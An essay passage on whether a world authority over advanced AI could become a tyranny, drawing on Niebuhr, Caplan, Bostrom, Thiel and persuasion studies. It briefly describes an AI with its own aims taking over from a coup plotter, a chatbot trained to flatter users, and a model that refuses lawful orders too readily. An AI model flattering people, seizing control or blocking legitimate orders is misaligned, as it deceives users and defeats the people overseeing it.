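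Ordinary people would also lose some of their ability to make trouble, and Niebuhr thought fair treatment depended on that ability. Workers have usually made trouble by stopping work. If machines did most of the work, a strike would put very little pressure on rulers, even those who had come to office honestly.

A reader commenting on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him and cannot easily use people to check it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, he would have made it easy for it to take over. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but one with the pride Niebuhr described would probably assume he was in control.

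### Rivals and successors

Bryan Caplan, the economist whose ideas Somin borrowed, puts the most weight on outside rivals. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he asked what would let a totalitarian government last. Such governments have usually softened after the first ruler died and his successors lost faith in the cause, as happened after Stalin and Mao. A regime could try to prevent this by shielding its future leaders from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind freer countries. In an earlier summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger was "movement in the direction of world government".

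In the chapter, Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if the number fell to one. He admitted that he was guessing, but the gap between these two figures shows how much his estimate depended on whether rival countries continued to exist.

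AI could make competition between states a weaker check on tyranny. The Soviet Union needed independent-minded physicists to build its weapons, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, became its best-known dissident. A government whose AI systems did most of its research would need fewer people like him and could keep up with freer countries while shutting its own people in. Separate states would then be less of a protection than Caplan thought. A single authority would still be more dangerous than separate states in this respect, but by less, because tyranny would be easier everywhere.

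AI might also solve the problem of succession. A ruler could leave machines with instructions to enforce his policies after his death, and they would not grow old or lose interest. This assumes the machines would follow their instructions for decades, through many replacements, which nobody knows how to guarantee. The founders of an honest authority could also use such machines to protect its charter from their successors, including those with good reasons to change it.

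### Persuading voters and persuading supervisors

Checks inside an authority depend on people who disagree with it. If AI could talk them out of their objections, elections and votes would continue but do much less to limit the authority's power.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions, and measured opinions before and after. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the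 average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

The advantage seems to come from quantity. AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. In a study of 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperform standard campaign advertisements.

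When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the same people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. They gave American voters a chatbot for four weeks, then assigned 3,160 of them to different versions of it. One version had instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that version had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote, the shift was about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion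 by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert version had so little effect partly because 40 percent of its targets never discussed the subject, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to prompt them. The rest usually read only a few sentences about it. Users also found the altered assistant more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results fit together because AI is very persuasive in long conversations about an issue, and most people seldom have them. A world authority that ran everybody's chatbots would probably not win the public over with occasional remarks. It might do better than Velez and colleagues, who kept their instructions restrained and did not train a model specially to persuade. They expected independent audits to catch a biased chatbot and annoyed users to leave it. An authority with a monopoly on advanced AI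 could forbid the audits, and its users would have no alternative to switch to.

The few dozen people who supervised the authority would be much more exposed to AI persuasion than the public. A board member voting on whether a new model was safe might spend an hour questioning the authority's own AI and getting long answers full of facts. That is closer to the conversations in which AI beat the debaters than to a chat about planning a trip. Although the persuasive effect fades within months, it could still sway a vote held the next day.

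### What an AI-advised ruler would know

Rulers are open to persuasion too. But AI could reduce the ignorance that, in Niebuhr's view, frightened subordinates create. During the Great Leap Forward, satellite images and a program that estimated crops from them could have shown Mao the real harvests without relying on officials who were afraid of losing their posts. A ruler could also have AI read every local report instead of relying on a summary.

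But a program can learn to please people without fearing them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise their bad ideas. The company had not intended this, and attributed it partly to training that gave too much weight to users' approval. If a ruler rewarded an AI for agreeable answers, it would likewise learn to give more of them.

Better information does not cure self-deception either. A ruler who wants to believe that his critics are foreign agents can ask for evidence, and a persuasive AI system can supply plenty. Phillips (2026), in *Christian Realism and Black Boxes of AI-Enabled Warfare*, compares AI with the Urim and Thummim, the oracles through which God spoke in Exodus, because people may accept information from AI without knowing where it came from. A ruler could consult an AI system that repeats his own wishes back to him and think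 he had been humble enough to take advice.

AI would probably make a tyranny less deadly but harder to remove. Its rulers would cause fewer famines because they would be less likely to believe false reports, and they would discover more of the plots against them.

### Thiel's warning and Bostrom's case for stronger governance

Christian realists who write about AI have often had other concerns. Phillips is interested in war. *Comparing the Existential Threats* (2024), a conference paper, applies Niebuhr's thought to both nuclear weapons and AI and recommends continuing dialogue. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has made the best-known Christian argument against a world authority over AI. He draws on prophecy rather than Niebuhr.

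Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco between September 16 and October 6, 2025 (The Catholic Herald, 2026). Reason obtained recordings and quoted them in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Thiel expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking about Armageddon all the time and promising "peace and safety". He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they "argue for world government to stop science". The charge has some basis in Yudkowsky's case, because he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would ban some AI research.

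Thiel's view is partly close to Niebuhr's. He takes his picture of the Antichrist from a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which a gifted humanitarian sincerely believes he is completing Christ's work. Niebuhr would have recognized that belief as pride of spirit. Thiel also sees the danger in his own country, America, which he called the natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the "katechon", a power that holds the Antichrist back. The katechon comes from one of Paul's letters, and a theologian writing for USC Dornsife objects that Paul never explains what this power is. Unlike many believers in the prophecy, Thiel told his audience that they had choices to make.

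*EA as Antichrist*, an essay that sets out Thiel's reasoning, also argues that we should accept more risk from AI because people fight over existing wealth when an economy stops growing, and AI looks like the only source of growth in the near future. Supporters of a cap on training have to count lost growth as a cost. But a war over AI or an AI disaster would also end growth, so the argument does not show how much risk to accept.

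Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and has written two essays about the Antichrist with Sam Wolfe. In the second, he says the subject interests him mostly because nobody else is talking about it, which Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls untrue. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Niebuhr would also have noticed that the argument serves Thiel's interests, though it could still be right. Lichtenberg's better point is that nobody can discuss the details of a regulation with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist.

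Thiel's description also fits Bostrom badly. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-edited the book that contained Caplan's chapter. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, which stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Police who act mainly after a crime would be too late, and a country that watched its own citizens closely would still be at risk from people in other countries. Bostrom concluded that such a world would need far more preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

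Bostrom also acknowledged that a tyrant could use those powers. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, complains that the essay treats him as an advocate of positions he "merely analyzes". His case depends on there being a black ball. Dangerous AI does not yet fit his example, because large training runs take expensive chips that few people can get. If the cost kept falling, it eventually would, and by his reasoning the kind of authority that Caplan feared most would then be needed.

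Others have defended world governance more directly. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, told researchers who study global catastrophes that they had a libertarian bias, and that "there are also risks of anarchy". *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues from theories of international relations that humanity will probably come under a world system of governance if it survives, and that such a system would reduce the risk of extinction. But it defines the system as one that can settle disputes and "promote trust and cooperation", which excludes the kind of world order that worried Niebuhr.

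### Companies and governments with the same power

If no international body controls the most advanced AI, companies and national governments will. The people who run them have the same human failings as international officials. Niebuhr criticized pessimists about human nature for exempting rulers from their pessimism, and a critic who suspects only international officials makes the same mistake.

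The head of an AI company has directors, customers and a government to restrain him, but his investors want him to win and his government may want to use what he builds. Davidson and his co-authors list company heads, heads of state and generals among the people who might attempt a coup. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if rival campaigns all rely on the same few models, power could pass to the companies that supply those models, because the companies decide which positions the models will produce arguments for.

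To compare a joint laboratory with a national project, suppose each has a model far better than any other at breaking into computers. The head of the project receives a report, probably accurate, that a company in an outside country is secretly training a rival model. He wants to use his model immediately to wreck the company's work and tell his supervisors afterward. He sincerely thinks waiting would be dangerous. If the attack succeeds, he will have an unrestricted copy of the model and evidence that he can act without permission.

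In a joint laboratory under Forethought's plan, the model would probably be running already, so he would need only engineers, who would come from several countries. A German engineer who objected could tell her own government, which could switch off the computers. That is a strong check if she finds out, but she probably would not in the far more secretive laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed. The founders might also approve of the attack, since it would protect their lead and injure only an outsider. The outsider could not appeal to anyone, and no other laboratory could say what the model was able to do.

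In a national project the head would answer to a president, who would have even more reason to approve, because the competitor was foreign and a success would be popular at home. The engineers would mostly be fellow citizens, and an objector would look disloyal. Legislators and journalists might uncover the attack years later, as a Senate committee uncovered the CIA's assassination plots in 1975, but the injured company's country would have no vote. But other countries would still have their own projects. They might detect the attack and retaliate, and an engineer could flee to one of them with the evidence. The president would have to consider these risks, although fear of those projects would be his main reason for attacking.

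The joint laboratory has more people inside it who might object than the national project does, but fewer people outside it who could respond. Which is safer depends on how far ahead the national project is. If rivals are a few months behind, they restrain it, and a joint monopoly would lack that restraint. If it is so far ahead that nobody could retaliate, it becomes in effect a world authority, answerable at best to the voters of one country. The joint laboratory would then be safer, provided its members could see what its head was doing.

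### What the proposed checks assume about people

Forethought's rule that six of the nine founders must agree to unlock the model weights relies on six of them not giving in to temptation at once. If each founder has a 10 percent chance of being willing to join in some misuse, and they decide independently, the chance that at least six are willing is about 6 in 100,000. But five of the nine (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance. If those five always act together, they need only one of the other four, and the chance rises to about 3 percent. Replacing two of the five with countries outside the alliance, such as Brazil and India, would cut it to about 0.2 percent, so the choice of founders may matter more than the encryption.

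Keeping several independent developers would check an authority's power without relying on anyone's virtue. Developers with comparable systems could test the authority's claims, and its unhappy staff could leave to work for them. This check is the closest to Niebuhr's belief that justice rests on a balance of forces. But competition also makes developers hurry, which is one reason people proposed an authority. An authority could instead license three or four laboratories in different countries and have each examine the others' models. That would work as long as the laboratories remained rivals, but like firms in a cartel, they might agree to overlook each other's faults.

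Developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. Davidson and his co-authors want those rules to forbid a model to help anyone seize power, including the head of the project that built it. Such a model would refuse as General Xu did, and all its copies would refuse at the same time. The people who write the rules need not be unusually virtuous, because they can write them before anyone knows who will be tempted. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusal, so the check depends on engineers who are honest or watched by others. A model that refused too readily could also paralyze an authority in a real emergency, since a lawful order to shut down a foreign data center may look much like an attack.

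Outside examiners could help watch an AI authority. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. An AI authority could accept examiners on similar terms, and its charter could give them a right of entry that does not depend on the authority's goodwill.

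This assumes that examiners care more about being right than about getting along with the people they see every day. Resident examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the crash of 2008 and did not prevent it. A review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York the following year found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating the examiners would help, and so would letting countries outside the project choose some of them, since those countries would have the most to fear from the project.

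An expiry date works only if those who hold power let it lapse or others are strong enough to make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for 25 years from 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to make the nuclear powers disarm in exchange for renewing it. Many of those countries had good reasons to want the treaty to continue, but a temporary inequality became permanent without anyone seizing power. An AI charter could end automatically every ten years unless a large majority voted for a new one, so that the least powerful members could bargain with their votes each time.

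An expiry date works better for an inspection agency than for a laboratory, because after a laboratory closed, its members could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy of the model weights.
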